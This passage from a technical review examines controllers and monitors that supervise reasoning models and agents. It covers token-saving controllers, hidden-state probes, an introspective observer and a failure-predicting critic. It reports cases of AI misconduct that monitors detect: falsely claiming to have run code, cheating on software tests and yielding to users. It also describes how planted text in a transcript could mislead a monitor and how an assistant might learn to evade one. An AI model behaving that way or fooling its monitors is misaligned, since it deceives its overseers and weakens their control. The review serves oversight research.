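Wen and colleagues also used much larger models as the controller, with the same four commands and no training for the task. The worker was again R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table averages the published scores over the five benchmarks in this comparison, so the first and last accuracy figures differ from those above.

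| Controller | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | – |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 46.9% | −53% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 47.2% | −67% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.8% | −60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.2% | −50% |
| MetaCtrl | 62.8% | −54% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the large models used as controllers, has 552 billion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as MetaCtrl. But the worker did better with no controller than with any of these large models. A smaller one, Qwen-3.8-Flash, more than doubled the worker's output on MATH-500 and lowered its accuracy to 71.4%.

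Three of the large models often hurried the worker on difficult problems, as the 4B model did before training. They are presumably much better at mathematics than the worker, but they lacked experience of how this particular worker behaves after an interruption, which is hard to infer from general knowledge.

The comparison gives MetaCtrl an advantage, because it was trained with the same worker used in the test. The result supports the claim that training mattered more than size, but it doesn't show that 4 billion parameters are enough, because nobody trained a large controller in the same way. Size did matter among the small controllers. On GPQA Diamond, a controller that started from a 1.7B model saved 14% of tokens, compared with 58% for the 4B version.

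### What the transfer to other workers shows

The controller learned from mathematics problems and a single worker, so its results on other tasks and workers are some evidence that it learned a general skill. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-14B wrote 33% fewer tokens and its score rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which SOMA also supervised, wrote 43% to 67% fewer tokens on the benchmarks Wen and colleagues tried and lost no accuracy on any of them.

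However, these workers are similar. All are open models that write long, visible chains of thought, and the R1-Distill models learned to reason from the output of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The Llama version has a different architecture, but the controller receives only the text, which probably has similar patterns. The transfer is therefore weak evidence that the controller would work with a terser worker, and no evidence that it would work with an agent that can take actions such as deleting files.

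The 32B worker's average score barely changed with MetaCtrl, going from 62.3% to 62.1%. This could mean that MetaCtrl changed hardly any answers, or that it spoiled about as many as it corrected. SOMA's calibration counted spoiled and corrected answers separately, and a user choosing a controller would want both numbers.

### Meta-Reasoner: choosing a strategy

MetaCtrl's commands contain nothing about the problem itself. An earlier line of controllers, starting with *Meta-Reasoner* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025), gives the worker fuller guidance. *Meta-Reasoner* separated the choice of strategy from the reasoning. *Meta-R1* (2025), a proposal for giving reasoning models metacognition, cites it.

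In Meta-Reasoner, after the worker writes a reasoning step, the system condenses the worker's recent reasoning into a short progress report. The supervisor reads only this report and picks a strategy, such as going back to the point where an error occurred, restarting with a different approach, splitting the task into parts or checking the steps that look weakest. The worker receives the strategy as an instruction and writes its next step.

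A contextual bandit makes the choice. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between machines that have paid well and machines that are still untested. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each choice, which here is the progress report converted into a list of numbers. Meta-Reasoner uses an algorithm called LinUCB, which gives each strategy a score and picks the highest:

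*score = estimated reward + c × uncertainty of the estimate*

Suppose backtracking has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and restarting has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With *c* = 1, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the system restarts, partly to learn more about that strategy. With *c* = 0.2, they are 0.62 and 0.56, so it backtracks. A separate language model then rates the worker's progress. The system subtracts a penalty for the number of steps and uses the result to update its estimate for the chosen strategy.

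Sui and colleagues tested Meta-Reasoner on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o-mini solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 89% with Meta-Reasoner. Chain-of-thought prompting got one attempt and no feedback, so other systems that search or revise are fairer comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved 65%, and a multi-agent method called MACM solved 80%.

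A bandit is an odd fit for this job in one respect, because it credits a strategy with the progress seen right after it and ignores how that choice changes later situations. Restarting, for example, discards work and may look bad for several rounds before it helps. MetaCtrl's reward handles such cases better because it is given only after the final answer. The published algorithm also resets the bandit for every problem, so with seven strategies and perhaps a dozen rounds, it would have little time to learn which ones work.

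### Cognitive Demand Steering: advice with an effort budget

*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops both the bandit and the fixed list of strategies. In Cognitive Demand Steering (CDS), a language model writes the guidance in its own words. The same model performs every role, with a different prompt for each, and no component needs training.

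CDS begins by rating the task from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and keeps the four highest. In each round, an evaluator reads the reasoning so far and estimates its uncertainty, the risk that it is going in circles and the risk that it contradicts itself. The evaluator also lists missing information and specific things to check. Another call rates how much of each demand remains. A formula turns these ratings into an effort score:

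*effort = 0.45 × highest remaining demand + 0.25 × average remaining demand + 0.75 × uncertainty + 0.75 × instability*

If the remaining demands are 4, 1 and 1, uncertainty is 0.8 and instability is 0.4, the score is 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.2, which means level 3 of 5. The controller then writes a single next action and some checks for the worker to perform. The worker receives this advice with limits on how many new steps and alternative branches it may write. In one mathematics problem, the advice specified which expression to substitute for 1/*z* and which part of the result to maximise.

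Scoville and colleagues compared CDS with Meta-Reasoner on three commercial models, averaging the results over six sets of math, science and programming problems. The "dynamic" version of Meta-Reasoner can add new strategies to its list.

| Average accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Meta-Reasoner, fixed list | 80.7% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
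| Meta-Reasoner, dynamic | 81.8% | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| CDS without demand ratings | 83.9% | 78.7% | 70.9% |
| CDS | 84.2% | 79.2% | 71.8% |

The demand ratings, which give the method its name, add between 0.3 and 0.9 points, so nearly all the benefit comes from the rest of the system. The ratings may save some work, since the version without them always used maximum effort, but Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler version could do about as well with fewer tokens. It is also unclear how much supervision helps. Gemini finished about 96% of the problems in a single round, which means the worker wrote its whole solution before the evaluator had any reasoning to judge. Much of Gemini's gain therefore probably came from the advice it received at the start.

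The baselines are also odd. GPT-5.4 solved 5% of the AIME problems when asked directly, while the 7B worker in the MetaCtrl experiments solved half of a similar set. A frontier model would score that low only if something in the set-up kept it from reasoning or from giving its answer in the expected form. The main reported gain, 21.9% over asking directly, therefore means little, and the comparison with Meta-Reasoner is more useful.

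### Commands without content, and advice that may be wrong

One of Scoville and colleagues' examples shows what can go wrong with specific advice. The task was to find the fewest moves that let two pieces on a network swap places without colliding. In the first three rounds, the system settled on Suurballe's algorithm, a standard way to find two separate paths, and implemented it in full. Its estimate of its own uncertainty fell almost to zero, but the algorithm was wrong for this task because the two pieces can follow each other along one shared path to a loop, swap there and return. The evaluator found this counterexample in the next phase, the estimate jumped to 0.8, and the system reached a correct solution by the last of its twelve permitted rounds.

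The case is a success, as Scoville and colleagues say, but the evaluator was most confident while the plan was wrong. This matters because CDS uses low remaining demand as a reason to stop early. The evaluator and the worker were also the same model, so they were likely to share mistakes.

MetaCtrl can't recommend an algorithm, right or wrong. The worst it can do is stop the worker too early, by saying "The reasoning is sufficient" when it isn't, which the worker may act on. When the worker lacks an idea, the most MetaCtrl can do is leave it time to find one. Of the approaches here, only advice in words could supply the idea. Such advice makes most sense when the supervisor has information the worker lacks, such as a test result, or when a check outside the model can catch bad advice. Without either, MetaCtrl's shorter list of commands looks safer. When Wen and colleagues added just one more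 command to that list, to check the work, both accuracy and token savings got worse on all five benchmarks.

### Behavior Cue Reasoning: training the worker to give signals

All of these systems interpret whatever the worker writes and don't change its weights. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trains the worker to be easier to supervise. Its workers, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, learned to write three markers in their reasoning: "answer" before their current best answer, and either "continue" or "stop" after it. A supervisor can read these markers with a simple program, and can also insert one to try to change what the worker does next.

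To make the training data, Cui and colleagues cut existing chains of thought at each step and made the model answer immediately. They inserted that answer into the reasoning whenever it differed from the previous answer, then trained the model on the result. The retrained models did as well as the originals or slightly better. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 62.5% to 69.2% on AIME 2025.

The workers did not always follow an inserted marker. On AIME, both stopped every time the marker called for it, but when it called for continuing, they went on to another answer only about a third of the time. In Cookingworld, a text game about preparing meals, they followed "stop" 55% and 63.5% of the time, and almost never when it came at the first answer. Training makes a worker likely to respond to a marker but does not guarantee it, so the harness still has to enforce any stop that must happen.

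The sequence of answers was the most useful signal for saving tokens. Cui and colleagues trained a monitor that saw only each new answer and the number of lines of reasoning between answers. It removed up to half of the wasted tokens on AIME. When the monitor saw the full reasoning, it learned to predict when the worker was about to stop anyway, but this helped little with runs that were never going to succeed.

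The largest effect was on safety. In Hazardworld, a grid game with forbidden tiles, a rule-based monitor checked every move that the worker proposed while reasoning and stored the latest safe one. If the worker chose an unsafe move, the monitor substituted the safe one, or no move if there was none. Success rose from 46% to 96%. In over 80% of the runs of reasoning that ended in an unsafe move, the worker had also considered a safe one. These results depend on a monitor that was almost never wrong, which Cui and colleagues could build because the game's rules are simple. Language models that they trained to recognise unsafe moves did far worse, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of at most 66%, compared with 99.5% for the rules.

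Retraining has to be repeated for each new worker, and only someone with access to the weights can do it. It also works best when an answer is short enough to write out repeatedly, such as a move in a game rather than a thousand-line patch. MetaCtrl needed one round of training and then worked on several models. Cui and colleagues found that their monitor failed to learn when it had to decide after every reasoning step, and took this as evidence that markers are needed. Wen and colleagues' controller did learn from decisions at paragraph breaks in an unmodified worker's text. This may be because its training on live runs showed the effect of its commands, while Cui and colleagues' monitor learned from recorded runs.

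Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to retrain the worker. The case is stronger when a supervisor must know what the worker is about to do, because the worker may not state a proposed action clearly enough in its ordinary reasoning for a program to check it before the worker acts.

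## Monitors that read hidden states or numbers instead of text

SOMA and MetaCtrl judge a worker by the reasoning it writes. That reasoning may leave out whatever produced the answer or contain text that somebody wrote to mislead its readers. Some supervisors therefore read the worker's hidden states, or give their controller only numbers.

### What text leaves out and what it lets in

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, a post by the AI oversight research group Transluce, raises the question of whether a model's chain of thought determines its answer or justifies one it had already reached. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, for the total number of black spots on all living giraffes, and its median estimate was 175.5 million. When they added that the user had a bet and that an estimate above 175.5 million would send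 a donation to a bad cause, the estimates shifted downward. A monitor that reads one of these lower estimates would find it plausible and see no clue in the text that the bet had influenced it.

The model gave those estimates without a chain of thought, but a chain of thought can have the same gap. The paper cites earlier research in which written reasoning often omitted what had driven the answer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which runs activations through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

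Written reasoning is still good evidence when it contains a sign of trouble, as it did when SOMA forced a refusal, but the absence of such a sign is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Text in the transcript can also mislead a language model that monitors it. An agent that reads web pages and emails copies parts of them into its transcript. If one contains a sentence such as "the supervisor has already approved this step", the monitor reads it too and may act on it. A stored note can carry the same sentence into later tasks. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, argues that input that can manipulate a language model can in principle also manipulate a second language model used to guard it.

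### The Cognitive Companion: a probe for loops and drift

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a supervisor that runs alongside an agent and watches for it repeating itself, drifting off the task or getting stuck. They tried it with two monitors.

One monitor is a second copy of the worker's own language model, Gemma 4 E4B. After every second step, it reads the worker's three latest steps and labels them as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it finds a problem, it writes a short piece of guidance, which the harness adds to the worker's input. The monitor took up about 11% of the running time.

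The other monitor is a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property of a model's work from its hidden states. Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers, and each layer represents every token as 2,560 numbers. Khan and Khan take the numbers at layer 28 and average them over the last ten tokens. The probe multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a single number *z*. It then converts *z* to a probability that the worker is in trouble:

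*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

This is the inverse of the logit in SOMA's update rule. The supervisor intervenes when *p* exceeds 0.55, which happens once *z* passes about 0.2. The worker computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe added no running time that Khan and Khan could measure.

A probe needs labelled examples. Khan and Khan got theirs by running the language-model monitor after every step and merging its three kinds of trouble into one label, "degraded". The probe therefore can't distinguish a loop from drift. It also learned to reproduce the text-reading monitor's labels, including any mistakes. Hidden states may contain signs of trouble that the text lacks, but the probe couldn't learn them from these labels.

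The best training run had 35 examples, of which 10 were degraded. On examples held back from training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Probes at three other layers scored 0.72 to 0.78, but with only ten degraded examples, the difference could be due to chance. For the main experiment, Khan and Khan collected new examples, but only three were degraded, too few to calculate a held-out score.

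In the main experiment, each version and the worker alone ran three times on each of six tasks. The table gives the change in quality as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Khan and Khan count anything above 0.8 as large.

| Task | Type | Language-model monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
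| Consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Start-up design | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | | +0.05 | +0.47 |

Khan and Khan conclude that supervision helps on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and is neutral or harmful on structured ones, and they suggest switching it on only for the first two types. Their table hardly supports this, though the idea is reasonable, since the worker is less likely to get sidetracked on a task with a clear end point. The two loop-prone tasks moved in opposite directions, and so did the two structured tasks with the language-model monitor. Khan and Khan report an average of −0.29 for that monitor on structured tasks, but the two figures in the table average −0.03. For the probe, they report 0.00, but the table gives +0.37.

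The probe's advantage also depends heavily on the Liar Paradox task, without which its average falls from 0.47 to 0.16. Gemma graded its own work, and three runs are too few to separate an effect from chance. Khan and Khan found that some supervised runs matched or beat the worker alone even though the supervisor never intervened, which they call a "presence effect". Random variation is the simplest of the possible causes they list, and it could account for much of the table.

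Repetition is a more objective measure because a program can count it. In an initial test on the Liar Paradox, the language-model monitor reduced the overlap in wording between consecutive steps from 0.37 to 0.18. Across the six tasks of the main experiment, however, it had almost no average effect on repetition.

Khan and Khan also tried the language-model monitor with two smaller workers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It intervened about once per run, and quality didn't improve on any task. They suggest that models this small may be unable to act on guidance. The guidance may also have been poor, because the monitor was presumably the same small model. The quality measure was crude too. It relied mainly on response length and showed a change of exactly zero for both models.

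Khan and Khan describe their work as a feasibility study, which fits their evidence. They showed that a probe can trigger interventions with almost no run-time overhead, but not that the interventions reliably help.

### An observer trained into the same model

Chat models divide a conversation into turns, each with a role such as user or assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds two roles to Qwen3.6-27B, one that asks questions about the assistant and one, called the observer, that answers them. The observer is the same network in a different role, so it can draw on the internal activity behind the assistant's reply as well as on the words. It can be asked what the assistant will do before the reply, or what the assistant did afterwards. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it,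 but the observer identified the claim as false.

The first training stage taught the observer to answer immediately, using about 50,000 examples of two kinds. For the first kind, the researchers sampled five replies to a prompt and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write questions whose answers held for at least four of them. The observer had to answer these questions from the prompt alone. For the second kind, they instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to answer questions about how the assistant had behaved. In 15% of the trait examples, the answer used as the label mistakenly quoted a different reply.

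In the second stage, reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason before answering. One task was to predict how often the assistant would show a certain behaviour if the prompt changed in a specified way. The researchers made the change, sampled ten replies and counted. Apart from a small adjustment to the observed share, the reward was:

*reward = 1 − (predicted share − observed share)²*

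If the behaviour appeared in two replies out of ten, a prediction of 20% scored 1 and a prediction of 70% scored 0.75. In the other task, the observer had to pick from a list the option that described a feature of the assistant's next reply. The wrong options described replies by four other models. A description of a typical chatbot would fit several options, so the observer had to learn about this particular assistant.

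Because the two roles share weights, training the observer also changes the assistant, and the observer could end up describing an assistant that no longer exists. To limit this drift, the researchers alternated observer training with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes replies as the assistant and training pulls its token probabilities back towards those of the original model. The assistant kept its abilities. Its AIME 2026 score didn't change, and most other benchmark scores moved by a few points in either direction. But its style changed, and the median reply to a sample of the trait prompts shrank from 462 words to 314.

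The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered. With immediate answers, its average AUROC was 0.907. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read only the transcript, scored 0.828, and asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. The next-best method was the same Qwen model trained on examples of honest answers, which scored 0.864, or 0.884 with a prompt that also asked for honesty.

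| Misconduct | Observer | Honesty training and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a moral judgement to agree with the user | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Giving an answer it doesn't believe when a question mentions a harmful purpose | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Cheating on software tests | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Claiming to be human or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Letting values shift an estimate, as with the giraffes | 0.890 | 0.767 |

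The observer's lead over honesty training with the prompt comes entirely from the last row. Their averages over the other four rows are within 0.002 of each other. The last row still matters because it covers an influence that leaves no trace in the reply, which is where access to the model's internals should help most.

To check whether that access matters, the researchers trained two larger outside models on the same examples. Both averaged below 0.7, but they may have been poor monitors for reasons other than lacking access, since GLM-5.3 did far better as an outsider without this training. When every monitor had to reason and then state a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822, so the observer's advantage disappeared.

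Those figures come from conversations with the original Qwen3.6-27B. When the assistant was instead given the observer's retrained weights, the observer scored 0.899, but asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892. A developer who uses the retrained model in both roles would therefore gain almost nothing from a separate observer, though the training would still have been worthwhile. Keeping the original assistant preserves the observer's lead, but the retrained model must then process each conversation again before it can answer a question.

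The researchers never used the observer to steer the assistant. They kept its questions and answers out of the assistant's context, so its reports could not affect what the assistant did next. Nelson and Narens called a similar arrangement "spylike". The test on software cheating came closest to control. In it, the observer was asked whether a proposed tool call should run, wait for a person or be blocked, but the researchers only scored its answers and did not act on them. That test had only 40 items, half of them cheating. Cheating is much rarer in ordinary use, and AUROC doesn't show how many honest actions a supervisor would stop at a given threshold.

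They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. They did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads a full chain of thought, so its advantage over a system like SOMA is unknown.

### Gubernaut: a controller that never receives text

Sharma designed Gubernaut for agents that become defensive or aggressive when users insult or flatter them. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates each incoming message for emotional intensity, from 0 to 1, and for valence, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). Ordinary code measures how repetitive the incoming messages are. The controller is a fixed program that receives only these three numbers. It keeps a running score, which Sharma calls arousal, between 0 and 1:

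*provocation = intensity × max(0, −valence)*

*new arousal = old arousal + g × provocation − d*

Sharma withheld the constants *g* and *d* from the paper. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1. An insult with an intensity of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8 has a provocation of 0.72, so it raises arousal by 0.26. A friendly message has a provocation of zero however intense it is, so arousal falls by 0.1. Like SOMA's score, arousal builds up over several readings and can't go below zero.

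The controller then gives the worker one of four fixed instructions:

- The default is to reply calmly and on the evidence.
- If arousal is high, or a single message is extremely hostile, the worker should address the evidence and not mirror the hostility. The controller also reduces the randomness of the worker's word choice.
- If the messages keep repeating, the worker should drop its current approach and find a new angle.
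- For a few turns after a hostile episode, provided the latest message isn't hostile, the worker should treat the tension as over.

Sharma tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 with and without Gubernaut, on 17 single messages and five scripted conversations of ten turns. All four models then rated every reply for reactivity on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5. On the single messages, replies with Gubernaut were rated calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of worker and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had set a target of all 16 in advance and reports missing it. The average improvement was 1.48 points for Gemini, which was easily provoked, and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm. The 16 pairings are not fully independent, because the four judges scored the same four sets of replies.

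The comparison can't show that the controller produced the calm, because the worker under Gubernaut also had a different prompt, a memory and a document describing its values. The other worker had only a plain assistant prompt. Sharma has not yet tested a fixed instruction to stay calm and calls this the most important next experiment. A bug during development suggests that the controller may not be the cause. The bug kept the valence ratings from reaching the controller, so provocation was always zero and the instruction for hostile messages never took effect, but the prompts and the other settings were enough for that run to meet its targets.

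Sharma's main argument for the controller is that, for all four workers, arousal rose during attacks and fell after an apology. But the formula guarantees the fall whenever the small model rates a message as friendly or neutral, so this result mostly tests the ratings. None of the three numbers measures the worker's reply, so the controller can't detect whether its instruction had any effect. The Gubernaut project has released its data and code, so anyone can score the old replies again, but comparing the controller with a fixed prompt would require new replies.

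The controller receives no text, so an attacker's message cannot change its rule, and the controller can only choose among four harmless instructions. An attacker can still influence which one it chooses, because the small model that produces the ratings reads the raw message, which could cause it to report a friendly valence. The worker also reads the message, which could cause it to ignore its instruction. Sharma claims immunity only for the controller and has not tested that claim against deliberate attacks.

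*ATLAS-RTC* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the risk that the worker's output will violate a required format. It uses the probabilities the worker assigns to possible next tokens, including how evenly they are spread and how much probability falls on tokens that would break the format. Hostile text can still affect the estimate by changing what the worker is about to write, but there is no separate model reading the text that it could mislead.

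Reducing a conversation to three numbers discards almost everything in it. An early version of Gubernaut measured intensity without valence, and arousal rose when users apologised, because a sincere apology is also intense. Adding valence fixed that case. Sharma acknowledges that a hostile request in a warm tone still counts as friendly. The controller also can't detect a wrong answer, an invented test result or a dangerous tool call if the messages around it are polite. The judges scored how calm the replies were and how much the worker talked about itself, so the tests didn't measure whether its answers got better or worse.

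### Access, cost and blind spots

| | Cognitive Companion's probe | Introspective observer | Gubernaut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The worker's hidden states | The worker's weights, for retraining | The harness only |
| Preparation | Labelled examples and a new probe for each model | Two training stages for each model | None for a new worker |
| Running cost | Too small to measure | Another model call per question | One small-model call per message; total time not measured |
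| Can detect | Loops, drift and stalls, as a single label | Misconduct that somebody asks about, including some influences absent from the text | Hostility and repetition in incoming messages |
| Cannot detect | Which kind of trouble it has found | Problems that no question covers | Errors, false claims and harmful actions |
| Intervened in tests | Yes | No | Yes |

To reveal what the text omits, a monitor needs the right training labels at least as much as it needs access to hidden states. Khan and Khan's labels came from a model that had read the worker's text, while the observer's prediction labels came from what the assistant did across repeated samples, so the observer could learn tendencies that no single reply reveals. A probe trained on labels like the observer's would be a fairer test of hidden-state monitoring, and it could still take almost as little compute to run.

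The designs also differ in how misleading text can affect them. A probe can't follow an instruction, although an attacker's text will alter the hidden states it reads. The observer is a full language model with the whole conversation in its context, so a planted sentence could influence it as it could an ordinary monitor. The researchers did not test this. That is a serious gap for an agent that reads untrusted web pages, and the observer's high scores on misconduct don't show whether it would resist planted text.

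Customers who can't use a probe or train an observer can still do what the researchers did to label their tests and ask the same question again without the suspected influence. If an agent approves a plan after the user praises it, a supervisor can submit the plan several times without the praise and compare the verdicts. This needs no access beyond the harness, but it takes extra calls and a good guess about what to remove, and it works only for steps the harness can repeat without side effects.

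## Why accurate failure warnings can lower an agent's success rate

Detecting trouble helps only if the supervisor can then do something useful about it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer attached a critic, a small model that predicts failure, to three workers running as agents. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but acting on its warnings lowered the success rate in 26 of 36 comparisons. One worker's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points on a question-answering benchmark.

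### A critic with two ways to intervene

The critic is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that estimates, at each step, the probability that the run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 recorded steps, labelling each by whether its run eventually succeeded, so a sound step in a run that later failed was labelled as bad. On tasks not used in training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it rated a random step from a failed run as riskier than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. The 1,372 test steps come from only 21 tasks, so this figure is less certain than it would be with 1,372 independent steps.

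When the estimate exceeds 0.6, the supervisor intervenes in one of two ways. *Rollback* undoes the worker's latest action, restores the environment and lets the worker try again. *Append* leaves the action in place and adds a warning that the action may lead to failure, with a request to reconsider. The warning doesn't include a reason. The harness allows 15 actions and three interventions per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions of the supervisor, running each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to correct for overconfidence.

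The workers were Qwen3-8B and two much larger open models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Their tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HotPotQA (100 tasks) asks questions that require facts from more than one document.
- GAIA (30 tasks) contains jobs for a general assistant, which can involve browsing the web and using other tools.
- ALFWorld (202 tasks) simulates a household in text. The worker might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere.

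The critic's training data came from HotPotQA and GAIA and included no ALFWorld examples, so the AUROC of 0.94 doesn't measure the critic's accuracy on ALFWorld.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose a worker attempts *N* tasks alone and then attempts the same tasks under supervision. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails under supervision | Succeeds under supervision |
|---|---|---|
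| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

Vasudev and colleagues define three rates from these counts:

- The baseline failure rate, *p* = (A + C) / *N*, is the share of tasks the worker fails alone.
- The recovery rate, *r* = C / (A + C), is the share of those failures that succeed under supervision.
- The disruption rate, *d* = B / (B + D), is the share of the worker's own successes that fail under supervision.

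Supervision adds C successes and removes B. Since C is *N* × *p* × *r* and B is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *d*, dividing by *N* gives:

*change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d*

The change is positive when *p·r* is greater than *d* − *p·d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives the condition for supervision to help:

*p > d / (r + d)*

If the supervisor disrupts successes at the same rate as it recovers failures, supervision helps only when the worker would otherwise fail more than half its tasks. If it disrupts successes at three times the rate it recovers failures, that threshold rises to three quarters.

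The critic's accuracy affects both rates, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. If a critic never interrupted a good run, *d* would be zero and any recovery would be a gain. But a high failure rate doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. In a small coding test, Qwen3-8B had to write each patch in one attempt, with no tools, and failed 90% of the tasks. Warnings didn't change the success rate, and rollback lowered it by 2.2 points, well within the noise.

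### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the supervisor, and switching it on only if *p* exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. SOMA's designers similarly set its thresholds by counting spoiled answers.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B had a failure rate of 0.89, a recovery rate of 0.12 and a disruption rate of 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, so the formula predicts a gain:

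*0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045*

Out of 100 tasks, the supervisor would recover about 11 of the 89 failures and disrupt about 6 of the 11 successes, for a net gain of 4.5 points. There is a net gain even though the supervisor disrupts more than half of the worker's successes, because the worker has so few of them.

Now keep both rates and suppose that the worker fails only 36% of its tasks, as MiniMax-M2.1 does on HotPotQA:

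*0.36 × 0.12 − 0.64 × 0.56 = 0.043 − 0.358 = −0.315*

The same supervisor would now recover about 4 tasks in 100 and disrupt about 36, a loss of 31.5 points.

This second calculation is only an illustration, because the rates probably change with the failure rate. Part of the reason is luck. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance of solving each task, and its supervisor never intervenes. If the worker runs every task twice, 90% of the tasks it solved the first time will fail the second time, and 10% of its failures will succeed. The supervisor would appear to have a disruption rate of 0.9 and a recovery rate of 0.1 without having done anything. For a worker with a 50% chance on every task, both rates would be 0.5. The net change is zero in each case, but the separate rates reflect the worker's inconsistency as well as the supervisor's effect. Some of the 56% on ALFWorld may be lucky successes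 that the worker couldn't repeat. Vasudev and colleagues matched runs by task and random seed, which removes this effect only if the two runs stay identical until the first intervention. Running the worker alone twice and counting the tasks whose outcome changed would show how much of each rate is luck.

The pilot is also small. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (three per task) and 16 successes, nine of which supervision disrupted. If the recovery rate were 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would rise to 0.89 and the predicted gain would disappear.

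When Vasudev and colleagues ran all 202 tasks, Qwen3-8B alone solved 5.8%, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. At a 94% failure rate, the pilot's recovery and disruption rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but the four supervisors added only 1.1 to 2.8. Rollback, which had added 4.7 points in the pilot, added at most 2.1. The pilot correctly predicted that supervision would help but overestimated the gain, and a developer needs to know the size of the gain to decide whether a critic is worth running.

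### Results for the three workers

The table gives each worker's success rate alone and the range across the four supervisors.

| | HotPotQA: alone | HotPotQA: supervised | GAIA: alone | GAIA: supervised | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
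| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The losses on HotPotQA are the strongest evidence, especially for MiniMax, which lost 25.5 points even with the least harmful supervisor. GLM lost nothing with one version of rollback and under 4 points with the most harmful supervisor. GAIA had only 30 tasks, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about 12 points, so only MiniMax's loss there is clear.

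The largest gain on ALFWorld, 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B with warnings based on raw probabilities, is less certain. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014, roughly the chance of seeing a gain this large if supervision made no difference. But this was the best result from four supervisors, and a standard correction for testing four would require a value below 0.0125. If 0.014 is uncorrected, like the values in their tables, the gain narrowly misses that threshold. They treat it as evidence that the warnings helped, not as a precise estimate of how much, which seems right. For the other two workers, ALFWorld scores rose or fell by about a point.

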